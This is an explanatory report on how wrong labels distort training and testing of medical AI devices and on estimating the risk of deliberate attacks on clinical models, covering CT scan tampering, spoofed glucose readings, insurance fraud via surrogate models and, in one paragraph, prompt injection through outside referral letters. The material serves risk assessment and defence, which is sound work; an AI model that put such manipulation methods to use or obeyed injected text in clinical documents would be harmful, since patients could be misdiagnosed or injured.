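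Speckle is the easiest error to average out. Suppose the intensity is the share of label pixels replaced at random with black or white. Half of the replacements will match the original label by chance, so the highest intensity tested, 0.8, flips 40% of the pixels. If p is the probability that a pixel's clean label is liver, the probability that its noisy label is liver is q = 0.2p + 0.4, which still crosses one half at p = 0.5. Each image has 262,144 labelled pixels, and those inside the liver have thousands of similar neighbours, most of them still labelled correctly. Zhang, Hou and colleagues conclude that their network doesn't need highly accurate labels, but they have shown this only for speckle, which no radiologist produces. A radiologist who leaves out the tip of the liver mislabels all of its pixels together.

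The structure of the errors explains most, but not all, of the pattern. The speckle study used a very small network, with 0.89 million parameters, and reported the network's best score, which would hide damage from memorization later in training. The slide models stopped training after 15 passes through the data, which probably protected them too. A larger network trained for longer on the same labels might do worse.

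### Why a tolerable percentage doesn't transfer

The percentages in these studies measure different kinds of error: one in five slides with a wrong diagnosis, one in two scans with a ragged outline, and four in ten pixels flipped. The percentages alone therefore don't show which errors are more severe.

Even for a single kind of label, the overall error rate doesn't show which cases are mislabelled. A 10% limit on errors in SmartChest's training set would allow 956 wrong labels, so every pneumothorax film in it could be labelled negative and the data would still meet the limit.

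A manufacturer needs the two error rates, a and b, separately for each finding and for any group of patients its labelling process treats differently, such as those with follow-up films. It can then plant errors of the same kind in a well-checked part of its own data, retrain, and measure how sensitivity changes at the threshold the device will use. The resulting limit applies only to that device and labelling process, so the manufacturer has to measure again if it adds a hospital whose radiologists write "no change" more often.

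## What do wrong labels do to test results, and how are they found and corrected?

Wrong labels in a test set usually make a device look worse than it is. If the device's mistakes match the errors in the labels, it looks better than it is, which is more dangerous because the results don't reveal the problem. Software can flag many suspicious labels, but it tends to miss errors that follow a pattern and to flag correct labels for unusual patients. Someone therefore has to look at the films again, preferably with evidence that the device didn't have.

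### A good device and an imperfect standard

Suppose a manufacturer tests the triage device on 10,000 patients, 10% of whom have a pneumothorax. The device has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity (the share of patients without the disease whom it correctly leaves unflagged). The reference standard has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Its errors are independent of the device's, so the device is equally likely to be wrong whether or not the label is wrong.

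| | Patients | Positive labels | Flagged among these | Negative labels | Unflagged among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 1,000 | 900 | 810 | 100 | 10 |
| No pneumothorax | 9,000 | 450 | 45 | 8,550 | 7,695 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,350 | 855 | 8,650 | 7,705 |

The measured sensitivity is 855 out of 1,350, or 63%, and the measured specificity is 7,705 out of 8,650, or 89%. Measured sensitivity falls this far because a third of the positive labels belong to patients without a pneumothorax. The device correctly leaves most of these patients unflagged, but the test counts these correct results as misses. When a disease is rare, this can happen even if false positives make up only a small share of all labels.

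A manufacturer that knows the error rates of its reference standard can undo the distortion:

true sensitivity = (F × s − B) / (L − N × (1 − s))

F is the number of flagged patients (1,800), B is the number of those with a negative label (945), L is the number of positive labels (1,350), N is the number of patients, and s is the specificity of the reference standard. With s = 0.95, the formula gives 765/850, or 90%. In *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021) found in simulations that this correction works well if the errors are independent.

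However, this correction is unreliable when the disease is rare. If the manufacturer wrongly believes that s is 94%, the corrected sensitivity in this example rises to 99.6%, and at 93% it rises to 112%, which is impossible. Umemneku Chikere's team also got impossible values in some simulations where fewer than 10% or more than 90% of patients were ill.

In one clinical example, a cell test for precancerous changes had a sensitivity of 65% when judged against biopsy. But biopsy had an estimated sensitivity of only 74% and a specificity of 91%, and correcting for its errors raised the estimate of the cell test's sensitivity to 89%. The corrected figure is too high if the two tests tend to miss the same patients.

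### When the device repeats the labels' mistakes

With the same error rates, the device could miss exactly the 100 patients whom the reference standard misses, and its false alarms could include all 450 patients with a false positive label. Its measured sensitivity would then be 100% and its measured specificity 95%, although it would still miss one pneumothorax in ten.

A new test can appear more accurate than it is even when its errors only partly overlap with the reference test's. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an example in which the reference test finds only half of the patients with the disease. If the two tests' results have a correlation of 0.4 among patients with the disease, a new test with a true sensitivity of 80% appears to have a sensitivity of 96%.

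In medical AI, a device and the reference labels used to test it can easily share errors. A labelling mistake may get into both the training and the test data, and *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that deep networks are especially prone to copying a dataset's errors. A radiologist who sees the device's answer before setting the reference label may also copy its mistakes. Even when the device and the radiologist are carefully kept separate, both may miss a pneumothorax that doesn't show on the film.

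Statistical methods offer little help when errors are related. Both correction methods that Umemneku Chikere's team tested failed when the errors were clearly related. Latent class models treat the true diagnosis as unknown and estimate the error rates of several tests together. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* reports that these models also give biased results if they ignore shared errors.

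Label errors usually affect comparisons between devices less than estimates of a single device's accuracy. In the simulations in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, an imperfect reference standard had a limited effect on the difference in sensitivity or specificity between two tests, unless only one of them shared the reference standard's errors. A hospital that tests devices against its own labels could therefore choose wrongly between one trained on those labels and one trained elsewhere.

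### Wrong labels in well-known test sets

Popular test sets contain wrong labels, though researchers used to treat the labels as correct. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten popular test sets of images, text and sound, none of them medical, and estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average. For ImageNet, they confirmed errors in about 6% of the labels. Experts then found errors in 16% of a sample of images that the search had not flagged, so the team put the true figure closer to 20%. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, puts the ImageNet figure at 11.1%, based on a complete human relabelling. The estimates differ partly because many ImageNet pictures show several objects, and the studies don't all count the labels on those pictures as wrong.

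Medical test sets have similar problems. Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues compared the report-derived labels of 26,684 films from ChestX-ray14 with later readings by radiologists (*Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, 2022). The radiologists found no pneumonia-like opacity in 441 (55%) of the 808 films labelled "pneumonia", but did find one in 8% of the films labelled "no finding". Some of these disagreements aren't errors, because "pneumonia" and "pneumonia-like opacity" mean slightly different things.

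Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, checked MedCalc-Bench, which tests whether language models can calculate medical risk scores from patient notes. Its makers had used GPT-4 to extract the facts behind each answer. Ye's team found that at least 27% of the 1,047 test answers were probably wrong or impossible to calculate from the notes. Judging leading models by the original answers understated their accuracy by 16 to 23 percentage points. In *From Small to Large* (2026), an expert reviewed 50 medical questions and flagged two of the answer keys.

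Correcting labels doesn't always change which model comes first. Northcutt's team compared 34 ImageNet models and found their order largely unchanged on the corrected test set, but on the mislabelled images alone, correcting the labels almost reversed it. The model that ranked first with the wrong labels fell to 29th, and the one that ranked last rose to first. The team suggests that larger models had learned the labellers' habits.

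The team's choice of images probably caused part of that reversal. They used a ResNet-50 to find images with suspicious labels and suggest new ones, then compared models only on the images where people agreed with the suggestion. ResNet-50 was bound to do well on these, and it rose to second place.

Later results differ on how much correcting labels changes the ranking of models. When Guo corrected the labels of a benchmark made of difficult images, the leading models moved by at most two places. *RePOPE* (2025) corrected a test in which models identify which objects appear in a picture, and some models fell from near the top to the bottom.

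An experiment by Bernhardt and colleagues points to the likely reason for the difference. They tested two models on everyday photographs with 40% of the labels wrong. When the errors were random, the better model still scored higher. When the errors depended on what the image looked like, the worse model scored higher, with a measured accuracy of 46.5% against 45.9%, although its true accuracy was 65.8% against 69.9%. Both models had trained on labels with the same kind of errors, and the worse one had fewer safeguards against learning them.

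### More readers or a better test

The usual way to improve a reference standard is to have several people read each film independently. If three readers each have the 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity assumed above, and their errors are independent, a majority vote has a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 99%. The device's measured sensitivity then rises from 63% to 85%.

Real readers share some errors, so using several readers helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) cites day-to-day error rates of 3% to 5% for radiologists and disagreement of nearly 25% on certain tasks. An adjudicator settles only the cases on which the first readers disagree, and so can't correct a mistake that both of them made. The adjudicator also shouldn't see the device's answer. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* recommends recording how well the readers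 agree, because this can help correct the measured sensitivity and specificity.

Rereading only the films on which the device and the labels disagree takes less work than rereading them all. In the first example, it would cover 1,440 patients instead of 10,000. If the new readings were perfect, the measured sensitivity would be 91% and the specificity 90%, close to the truth. In the example with shared errors, rereading the disagreements would correct no labels, because the labels are already right in every one of them, so the measured sensitivity would stay at 100%.

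A manufacturer therefore also has to recheck films on which the device and the labels agree. In the second example, they agree on 8,200 negatives, but 100 of these patients have a pneumothorax. A random sample of 250 of these films has about a 95% chance of including at least one of the 100. To recognise such a patient, the manufacturer needs better evidence than a second reading of the same film, such as a CT scan taken the same day.

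Biopsy, CT and follow-up can help reveal wrong labels, but hospitals rarely collect them for everyone. Suppose a device has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and every patient it flags gets a CT scan, but only one in ten of the others do. If the manufacturer tests the device on only the scanned patients, its sensitivity will appear to be 99% and its specificity 47%. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* calls this partial verification bias. If the hospital chose at random which unflagged patients to scan, counting each of those scanned patients ten times removes the bias. Follow-up can also produce wrong labels, because a lung that has collapsed on tomorrow's film may have been normal today.

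### Confident learning on a table of counts

Confident learning finds suspicious labels by comparing each one with the predictions of a model that was not trained on it. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes the method, which the 2021 study of test sets also used. The following example applies it to an invented set of 1,000 films, 100 labelled "pneumothorax" and 900 labelled "normal".

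First, the manufacturer divides the films into four parts, trains a model on three and scores the fourth, and repeats this until every film has a score. These scores are out-of-sample predictions, so the model can't have memorized the label being checked.

Next, it sets a threshold for each label, equal to the average score for that label among the films that carry it. If films labelled pneumothorax have an average pneumothorax score of 70%, any film with a pneumothorax score of at least 70% counts as a likely pneumothorax, whatever its label says. If films labelled normal have an average normal score of 90%, any film with a normal score of at least 90% counts as likely normal. It doesn't count films that reach neither threshold. Separate thresholds help because models often give lower scores to a rare class.

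| | Likely pneumothorax | Likely normal | Total counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled pneumothorax (100 films) | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Labelled normal (900 films) | 18 | 582 | 600 |

The manufacturer then scales each row up to its full number of films. The first row becomes 90 and 10, and the second becomes 27 and 873. From these counts, the manufacturer estimates that 37 labels are wrong and that 117 films really show a pneumothorax. It can also calculate the two error rates that determine how label noise shifts a device's threshold: 27 of 117 pneumothoraces (23%) have a negative label, and 10 of 883 normal films (1%) have a positive one.

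By default, the method flags the 6 and the 18 films in the table as suspect. Another version ranks the films by how strongly the scores contradict the label and flags the estimated number, 37. The manufacturer can send the suspect films to a radiologist or remove them and retrain the model. If the manufacturer removes the estimated 37, the method gives each remaining pneumothorax film a weight of 117/90, or 1.3, to make up for those removed.

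Confident learning assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. Follow-up films whose reports say only "no change" break that assumption. If 60% of the pneumothoraces on these films are labelled negative, even an obvious case scores only about 40%, well below the 70% threshold, so confident learning doesn't flag the wrong labels. Bernhardt and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their own method. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that, on a set of everyday photographs, the errors confident learning picked out didn't match the ones people recognised.

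### Training around the errors

Some methods make training less sensitive to wrong labels instead of correcting them. Co-teaching trains two networks with different starting parameters. For each small batch of films, each network picks the films with the lowest loss, meaning those whose labels best fit its current predictions, and the other network trains on them. Because networks memorize scattered wrong labels late in training, most of the films they pick early have correct labels. A single network that chose its own films would tend to reinforce its early mistakes, a problem that Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CANNE*, describe for selection methods in general.

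On everyday photographs with 30% of the labels wrong, Bernhardt's team measured 64.1% accuracy for ordinary training and 66.5% for co-teaching. Training with correct labels gave 73.6%, so co-teaching recovered about a quarter of the lost accuracy. Relabelling a third of the training images recovered between 45% and 70% of it, depending on how the team chose the images.

Jin and colleagues try to avoid the circularity by using CLIP, a model trained separately on pictures and captions, to choose the first trustworthy images. They report 96.6% accuracy on small everyday photographs even with 80% random label noise. However, a model trained on captions may be poor at recognizing thin rims of air, and random errors are the easiest kind to overcome.

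A noise-corrected loss function uses the label error rates directly. In the earlier example, 30% of pneumothorax films had a negative label, so a film with an 80% chance of showing a pneumothorax has only a 56% chance (0.7 × 0.8) of having a positive label. The corrected loss converts the model's estimate of 80% to 56% before comparing it with the recorded label. This lets the model fit the recorded labels while its own estimate, which the hospital uses, stays at 80%. If the manufacturer has the error rates wrong, or they differ between first and follow-up films, the correction introduces a new error.

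None of these methods corrects the labels in a test set. If a model trained this way answers correctly where the test label is wrong, its answer counts as a mistake.

### Which labels to recheck first

Radiologists' time is limited, so Bernhardt and colleagues rank films by how much a recheck is likely to achieve:

priority = −log p(label) − H

Here p(label) is the probability that a model gives to the recorded label, and H is the entropy of its prediction, which is high when the prediction is uncertain. Suppose two films are both labelled normal. If the model gives the first a 95% chance of pneumothorax, its priority is 3.0 − 0.2 = 2.8. If the model gives the second a 60% chance, its priority is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. The first label is probably a plain mistake that a few readers will settle, while the second film might take several readings without producing a majority. After each round of readings,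 the model can be retrained on the new labels before it ranks the remaining films.

In a simulation on the 26,684 chest films, 12.6% of the labels were wrong at the start. Even with an ordinary model, this kind of ranking brought the share of correct labels to 90% with a third as many readings as random selection. The best result in the study was a fourfold saving. (The team left out H for the X-rays because it made little difference there.)

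The saving in a real hospital might be smaller. Getting from 87.4% to 90% means correcting only the easiest fifth of the errors. The researchers also created 1,254 of the 3,352 wrong labels themselves by flipping labels at random, and such errors are easier to find than those made by a program that misreads a certain kind of report.

One recommendation is to clean the test set to an acceptable level before spending anything on the training set. This is sensible because a manufacturer can't use unreliable test labels to tell whether cleaner training labels helped. In an experiment where the worse model looked better, rechecking 10% of the test labels brought the two models level, and rechecking 20% put them in the right order. The model under test should not choose which labels to recheck, because the corrections may then favour it.

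Other teams use similar rankings. *Robust multi-label surgical tool classification in noisy endoscopic videos* describes manually rechecking the 24,997 video frames on which a group of models had the highest error. *An automated method of identifying incorrectly labelled images* (2026) uses each image's loss history during training to choose images for senior physicians to review.

### Language models as labellers

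Ye and colleagues used a language model for most of the relabelling. Five copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search and a calculator, worked out each risk score from the patient's notes without seeing the original label. The team accepted a new label if at least four copies agreed. Three physicians then worked on 50 of the cases where the old and new labels differed most, calculating most of the scores without seeing either label. The new labels matched the physicians' answers 74% of the time and the old ones 20%.

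Those percentages apply only to the most disputed cases, and a single physician judged each one. Still, physicians judged about a quarter of the new labels in this group to be wrong, so agreement among copies of one model doesn't prove that a label is correct. If the models under test misread notes in the same way as Gemini, the new labels will overstate their accuracy, which could explain part of the gain of 16 to 23 points. It is reassuring that a model trained on the new labels beat one trained on the old labels by 13.5 points on cases that physicians had labelled.

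Models that read images can find gross errors. *Label Critic* (2024) used one to check organ outlines on CT scans and found 188 errors in outlines made by people, mostly aortas with part of the arch missing. The model's task, choosing the better of two outlines, is easier than deciding whether a faint shadow is disease. On harder photographs, the two AI judges in Guo's study found wrong labels in only 4% of one benchmark, whereas a human annotator found them in 10%. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets*, accept that language models can make labelling more efficient but say this advantage needs to be tested again in medicine.

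For now, a language model seems more useful for deciding which cases a clinician should see than for setting the reference standard alone.

### Does cleaning remove unusual patients?

The main objection to automatic cleaning is that it can mistake a rare case for a wrong label, because in both the label contradicts the model's prediction. Northcutt's team found that its method had flagged a correctly labelled photograph of an aeroplane, taken from inside the cockpit. A medical equivalent might be a pneumothorax in a patient lying down, where the air collects at the base of the lung instead of in its usual place.

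Correct labels are often flagged as errors, especially in well-labelled data. Across the ten test sets, people confirmed about half of the flagged errors, but in one set with few errors, the original label was right for 221 of the 275 flagged images. Guo found that 61% of the ImageNet pictures that all 66 models got wrong had wrong labels, so deleting all of those pictures would also remove hundreds that were correctly labelled.

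Deletion can also hide a device's errors. If a cleaning program had removed eight of the 11 films that Qure.ai's device missed, the measured sensitivity would have risen from 94.5% to 98.4% without any change in the device. If the program had also removed similar films from the training set, the device might miss even more such patients, and the test would contain too few of them to reveal the problem.

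Bernhardt and colleagues reply that their method sends suspect films to human readers rather than deleting them. If a label was right, the readers will normally confirm it, so a false suspicion only takes up their time. This is a good answer as long as the readers recognise the unusual presentation. Confident learning instead gives extra weight to a class that has lost films, which is a weaker answer. The weighting restores the total influence of pneumothorax films, but the films that remain are the typical ones, and extra weight cannot replace the kinds of patient that were removed.

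The objection applies more strongly to co-teaching and similar methods, because they skip high-loss films during training and nobody reviews which films they skip. Jin and colleagues say that cautious selection can leave out many correctly labelled but difficult images, and their method lets the network recover some of them later. Their tests use everyday photographs, so they don't show whether the network would recover images of a rare form of a disease. Benchmarks for cleaning methods may not answer this either. *CleanPatrick* (2025), a benchmark of skin images, counts a label as an error only if reviewers judged it "clearly wrong", which leaves out the borderline cases where a program is most likely to mistake a rare case for a labelling error.

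A manufacturer can check for this problem by comparing the films that its method removed or skipped with the rest by age, scanner, position and type of finding. If the method skipped 4% of all pneumothorax films but 40% of those from patients lying down, it has probably picked out a type of patient rather than wrong labels. It is safer to delete nothing from the test set. Films whose labels experts can't settle can stay in with a note, and the manufacturer can report the device's sensitivity with and without them.

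## How likely is a deliberate attack, and how can its risk be estimated?

Nobody can reliably estimate the probability that someone will attack a clinical model. The most plausible motive is money, and some doctors and hospitals already choose billing codes to get past insurers' software. Attacks meant to injure a patient are probably much rarer, because anyone with the necessary access usually has easier ways to cause harm. A manufacturer can still judge how hard an attack would be, test how often it would work and estimate how it would affect the patient.

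### Money as a motive

*Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019), a policy article in *Science*, makes the best-known case for concern. It begins with American health insurance, where companies process billions of claims a year and increasingly use machine learning to look for fraud. It calls medical fraud a $250 billion industry.

Upcoding, which is common, means billing for a more expensive service than the patient received. *Fourteen years of manifestations and factors of health insurance fraud, 2006–2020* describes a medical practice that billed a pre-vasectomy visit at the highest of five levels, as if it had included a comprehensive examination, although the record contained no blood pressure, pulse or weight.

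Other practices are harder to condemn. According to the *Science* article, the Endocrine Society's website advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers would probably refuse the claim. It suggested billing instead for the diseases that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure. Every code on the claim would be true, but leaving one out could lead the insurer to pay a claim it would otherwise refuse. Finlayson and colleagues see this as a sign that the incentives for more sophisticated attacks may already exist.

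Tools that could help an attacker are also improving. *A machine learning framework for predicting healthcare insurance claim denials* describes a model that predicts which lines of a claim an insurer will refuse. In a year of test data, checking the 20% of lines rated most likely to be refused would have caught 23,189 of 46,101 refusals before submission. Billers can legitimately use such a model to find mistakes such as a missed deadline. But it can also serve as a surrogate for the insurer's own system, and a dishonest biller could try code combinations on it until it no longer predicted a refusal.

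Image fraud could develop the same way. Suppose an insurer pays for removing a mole only if a melanoma model confirms the need. A fraudster might first send photographs of other patients' moles. If the insurer starts checking that each photograph matches the patient, the fraudster could alter the right patient's photograph instead. Finlayson and colleagues, in their earlier technical paper, add that expert reviewers would struggle to detect this in borderline cases, where they often disagree anyway. They also mention a Florida dermatologist who went to prison for 22 years after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures, which shows that the motive for such fraud exists without AI.

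The *Science* article also includes a hypothetical case in which a company alters scans taken after treatment so that an algorithm reports a successful drug trial. In another example, a doctor adds certain phrases to a record because an insurer would otherwise use its risk score to deny a patient a painkiller she needs. The technical paper notes that insurers also have motives, since altering mildly positive eye images could save them the cost of surgery.

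In *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper*, Finlayson (2019) says adversarial attacks are "nowhere close" to the biggest concern about medical machine learning. He didn't consider attacks on images realistic at the time because he could find no insurer or regulator using image models for approvals. He also thinks people are unlikely to hack diagnostic systems to hurt patients, since ways to hack pacemakers had been known for over a decade and few people seemed motivated to use them.

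He does expect people who would never send a fake image to be comfortable with rotating a real one or picking the most favourable of several. That seems right, so the most likely manipulation may be one that a doctor could defend as normal practice.

### Would an attacker bother with the model?

Someone who can alter an X-ray in a hospital's archive can usually alter the report as well, or file the X-ray under another name. With the triage device, an intruder could rewrite the result file. None of this requires knowledge of machine learning. On this view, adversarial inputs add almost nothing to a danger hospitals already face, and money for a more robust model would be better spent on passwords and encryption.

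Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019), in *CT-GAN*, provide evidence for both sides. They trained one image generator to add lung tumours to CT scans and another to remove them. Three radiologists then read 80 scans without knowing that 60 were altered. They diagnosed cancer in 89 of 90 readings of scans with added tumours, and missed it in 81 of 90 readings of scans with tumours removed. A prize-winning screening model was wrong on all 30 scans with added tumours and 26 of the 30 with tumours removed. (The paper's summary says it was wrong every time, but the detailed counts don't support that.)

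After learning about the attack, the radiologists read 20 more scans. They still misdiagnosed 60% of the patients with added tumours and 87% of those with tumours removed, though only ten of the 20 scans were altered. Cruder tampering was easier to spot. When a program pasted real tumours into ten scans, one of the radiologists identified all ten as fake, but also rejected three of ten genuine scans.

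In a separate test approved by the hospital, the team planted a device in a radiology department and intercepted a CT scan of a medical dummy as it crossed the network unencrypted. The archive's supplier, which had more than 2,000 installations, said encrypting this traffic was not common practice. The test shows that an attacker could reach scans in that hospital in 2019, but no doctor there read an altered scan of a real patient.

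Within ten minutes, the device had also captured the usernames and passwords of more than 27 staff. Sceptics could fairly cite this as support, since an intruder with a doctor's password could presumably change a report or a prescription without faking a tumour.

One reply is that a false image is harder to detect than a false report. If a false report omits a tumour, a surgeon who opens the scan may still see it. If an attacker removes the tumour from the scan, the report will match the scan, and anyone who opens either will be misled. This reply is good for visible edits like those of Mirsky and colleagues, but weaker for invisible noise, which leaves the disease in view and so mainly threatens decisions that no person checks.

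The scale of an attack doesn't by itself answer the objection. Malicious software could alter every scan automatically, and the CT method takes only milliseconds per scan, but such software could rewrite every result file just as quickly.

A larger gap in the sceptics' argument is that it assumes a break-in. A clinic that photographs a mole for an insurer's model already controls the photograph but has no access to the insurer's decision. A company running a drug trial may be in the same position with a regulator's algorithm. For either, manipulating the input may be the only way to change the output.

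Prompt injection needs even less access, because anyone who writes a referral letter or supplies a disc of images can add text to the input of a hospital's language model. Yang and colleagues name drug companies and healthcare providers among those who might use simple attacks on medical language models for their own benefit. The sceptics' case is therefore fairly strong for the triage device but much weaker for a language model that processes documents from outside the hospital.

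### Attacks and workarounds

Slee (2019), in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, objects to the word "attack". An adversarial attack changes an input to cause a model's mistake, while a workaround changes an input to correct one. Researchers in a laboratory can tell the two apart because they know the right answer, but in a clinic the right answer is often unknown, and then nothing in the data distinguishes an attack from a workaround. For example, a doctor who adds phrases to get her patient a painkiller is attacking the model if the patient doesn't need the drug, but working around a bad decision if he does.

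Slee compares such doctors to welfare caseworkers in Ontario, who learned to enter clients' details so that an automated system's decisions came closer to their own reading of the clients' needs and the law. He argues that treating doctors as the likely attackers adopts the insurer's point of view, and that security measures against them would also remove their room for judgement.

There is evidence that insurers' decisions need correcting. *Follow the Cuts in American Healthcare From 2001 to 2026* cites a federal audit of 15 large private insurers that run Medicare plans, which found that 13% of the requests for advance approval they had refused met Medicare's own coverage rules. The audit covered a single week in 2019, so it can't give a general rate, but it shows that some doctors who work around a refusal are right.

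Slee is less convincing when he says that the remedy suggested by Finlayson and colleagues would prevent workarounds. They propose storing a digital fingerprint of clinical data at the moment of capture, so that investigators can detect later changes. This would catch someone who edits a photograph afterwards, but not a doctor who chooses between two accurate billing codes or holds the camera at a different angle, so doctors could still use most of the workarounds that Slee most wants to protect.

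Workarounds can also cause harm that he doesn't discuss. If a doctor exaggerates a diagnosis to get a treatment approved, the false diagnosis stays in the record, where it can mislead the next doctor and become a wrong label in training data. A working appeals process would be safer for patients than either the workaround or a crackdown on it.

Frequent workarounds suggest that the product may be making bad decisions. If radiologists kept altering header data to get films past the triage device, the manufacturer should find out which films the device was wrongly rejecting before tightening security.

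### False glucose readings

The second demonstration of access targeted a measurement. In *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems*, Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2024) studied apps that predict a diabetic patient's blood glucose and suggest insulin doses. A sensor sends glucose readings to the app over Bluetooth, and earlier research had found a Bluetooth weakness that could let an attacker change the readings in transit.

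The team assumed that the attacker could alter only these readings and did not know how the model worked. The team tried to make the model predict high glucose when the patient's level was normal or low, an error that could lead to a fatal overdose of insulin. The table shows how often this worked for the least and most vulnerable of six patients, under two definitions of high glucose.

| True level | Above 125 mg/dL (fasting) | Above 180 mg/dL (after a meal) |
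|---|---|---|
| Normal | 67.4% to 100% | 44.2% to 97.9% |
| Low | 72.4% to 100% | 28.0% to 100% |

Elnawawy and colleagues describe their work as a demonstrated attack on the Bluetooth link, but they changed stored data and did not break into any system. They also used a published research model, because the model in the commercial app they had in mind is not public.

The false readings had to be above 125 or 180 mg/dL. A model that predicts high glucose from high readings is working correctly, and a nurse might well reach the same conclusion from the same numbers. The experiment therefore shows the danger of trusting an insecure sensor more than it shows a weakness peculiar to machine learning. A more robust model would help less than a secure link, or a second measurement before a large dose.

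### What is known about real attacks

In 2019, Finlayson and colleagues wrote that cutting-edge adversarial attacks had "yet to be found in the health care context". The Berkman Klein Center, a Harvard research centre whose members helped write the article, said at the time that adversarial examples had not yet had a significant real-world impact in any field. In 2024, Elnawawy and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported a real attack on the kind of glucose management system they studied.

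None of these statements comes with a systematic search of incident databases or security alerts, and they don't cover what has happened since. Even a thorough search could miss attacks, because an investigator would need the original file or its fingerprint, and a reason to check the suspect file against it. Fraudsters whose altered claims are paid also have a strong incentive not to disclose them.

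Suppose a manufacturer's system has been used for 1,000 hospital-years without a known attack. If hospitals would notice every attack, this record suggests with 95% confidence that the attack rate is below about three per 1,000 hospital-years. If they would notice only one attack in ten, the limit rises to about 30 per 1,000. Both limits rely on the assumptions that attacks on different hospitals are independent and that next year will resemble the past. A newly discovered flaw in widely used archive software would violate both assumptions.

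### Two probabilities

Manufacturers usually calculate the probability of harm by multiplying the probability that a hazardous situation occurs by the probability that the situation leads to harm.

A manufacturer can estimate both parts for the triage device's ordinary errors. Suppose a hospital takes 300 films a day and 1% show a pneumothorax, or about 1,100 a year. At the miss rate in Qure.ai's test, the device would leave about 60 of them unflagged. If one in ten of these patients then goes untreated for a dangerously long time, the hospital has about six hazardous situations a year. If one in 20 of those leads to serious harm, it can expect about 0.3 serious injuries a year, or about one every three years. The last two rates are invented, but a manufacturer could study real ones.

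The same calculation fails at the first step for attacks. Someone with a grudge might hide one patient's film, while malicious software in the archive might hide all 1,100. An average would not fit either case, and there is no past frequency to use in predicting which to expect.

The second probability, that a miss leads to harm, also can't be taken from ordinary errors. The device probably misses mainly small, faint pneumothoraces, some of which heal without treatment. An attacker can hide a large one and choose a night when the queue is long. A manufacturer that uses the harm rate from ordinary misses will therefore underestimate the danger of each successful attack.

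### Scoring exploitability

Exploitability can be scored without knowing how often attacks happen. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), for example, rates a vulnerability by where the attacker has to be, how complicated the attack is, what privileges it requires and whether a user has to help. It combines these ratings with the damage to the system into a score from 0 to 10.

The table shows the same kind of reasoning for an invisible change that makes the triage device miss a pneumothorax. The ratings are illustrative judgements, not CVSS scores.

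| | Outsider who supplies films on a disc | Insider who can change files in the archive |
|---|---|---|
| Films within reach | Only those on the disc | Every film, if the change comes before the device reads it |
| Knowledge of the model | None, and no view of its answers | Can see which films the device flags |
| Skill and effort | High: has to build a surrogate and hope the attack transfers | Moderate: can try changes and watch the result |
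| Easier ways to cause the same harm | Supplying another patient's film | Changing names or deleting films |
| Exploitability | Low | Medium to high |

The insider's rating depends on the hospital. If the X-ray machine digitally signs every film and the device rejects films with invalid signatures, the insider can no longer succeed by changing files in the archive, and the rating drops to low. The outsider's rating would rise if the manufacturer published its model, or if the device returned an exact score for every film on a disc.

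The row on easier methods affects what the manufacturer should do, but not how exploitable the model is. An insider who can't fool the model may change the name on the film instead. Signing the whole file, including the name, protects against both attacks, whereas adversarial training helps only against attempts to fool the model.

Elnawawy and colleagues argue that current scoring methods don't suit connected medical devices. For example, they object that CVSS rates a loss of service in a glucose system the same as one in a web application, although only the first can injure someone. This is true of the base score, but CVSS also has environmental metrics for adjusting that score to the setting.

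They argue more convincingly that scoring each component separately can miss dangerous combinations. A flaw that lets an attacker read data on a patient's phone seems minor by itself, but it becomes serious if the glucose sensor is also insecure, because the attacker can use meal times and recent insulin doses to choose false readings that will seem plausible. A manufacturer should therefore score the whole route from the attacker to the patient, which is difficult when customers can connect equipment from many other companies. In one case, the team found that a manufacturer had assessed the security of its eye-disease software but not of the camera that supplies the images. The camera came with an outdated Windows computer.

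### Can a score become a probability?

No data support converting ratings into attack frequencies, for instance by treating "low" as one attack in 10,000 hospital-years and "high" as one in 100. Such numbers would let the manufacturer compare attacks with every other hazard on a single scale, but multiplying them by a carefully measured harm rate would produce a result that looks measured even though the frequency was invented. An exploitability score also leaves out motive, and the pacemaker example suggests that people may leave a feasible attack unused for years.

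A better approach is to estimate everything except the number of attempts. Suppose the manufacturer attacks its own device, using films that have passed through a real archive, and hides 60% of large pneumothoraces. Suppose also that one in ten patients whose pneumothorax is hidden goes untreated dangerously long, and that half of those are seriously harmed. The attacks would then seriously injure about three of every 100 attacked patients.

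Ordinary errors in the earlier example caused 0.3 serious injuries a year. Attackers would have to target ten patients a year at the same hospital to match that. People with security experience can discuss whether a single insider could plausibly do this, even though they can't say how likely it is. At the same injury rate per targeted patient, malicious software that attacked all 1,100 patients would cause about 33 serious injuries a year, so a control that prevents mass tampering deserves priority even if such an attack seems remote.

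For committees that still want a probability, the manufacturer should give a range, say who estimated it and on what grounds, and check whether the decision would change at either end. If a control is worth having whether attacks occur once in 100 hospital-years or once in 10,000, the committee doesn't need a more precise estimate.

### Rates that can be sampled

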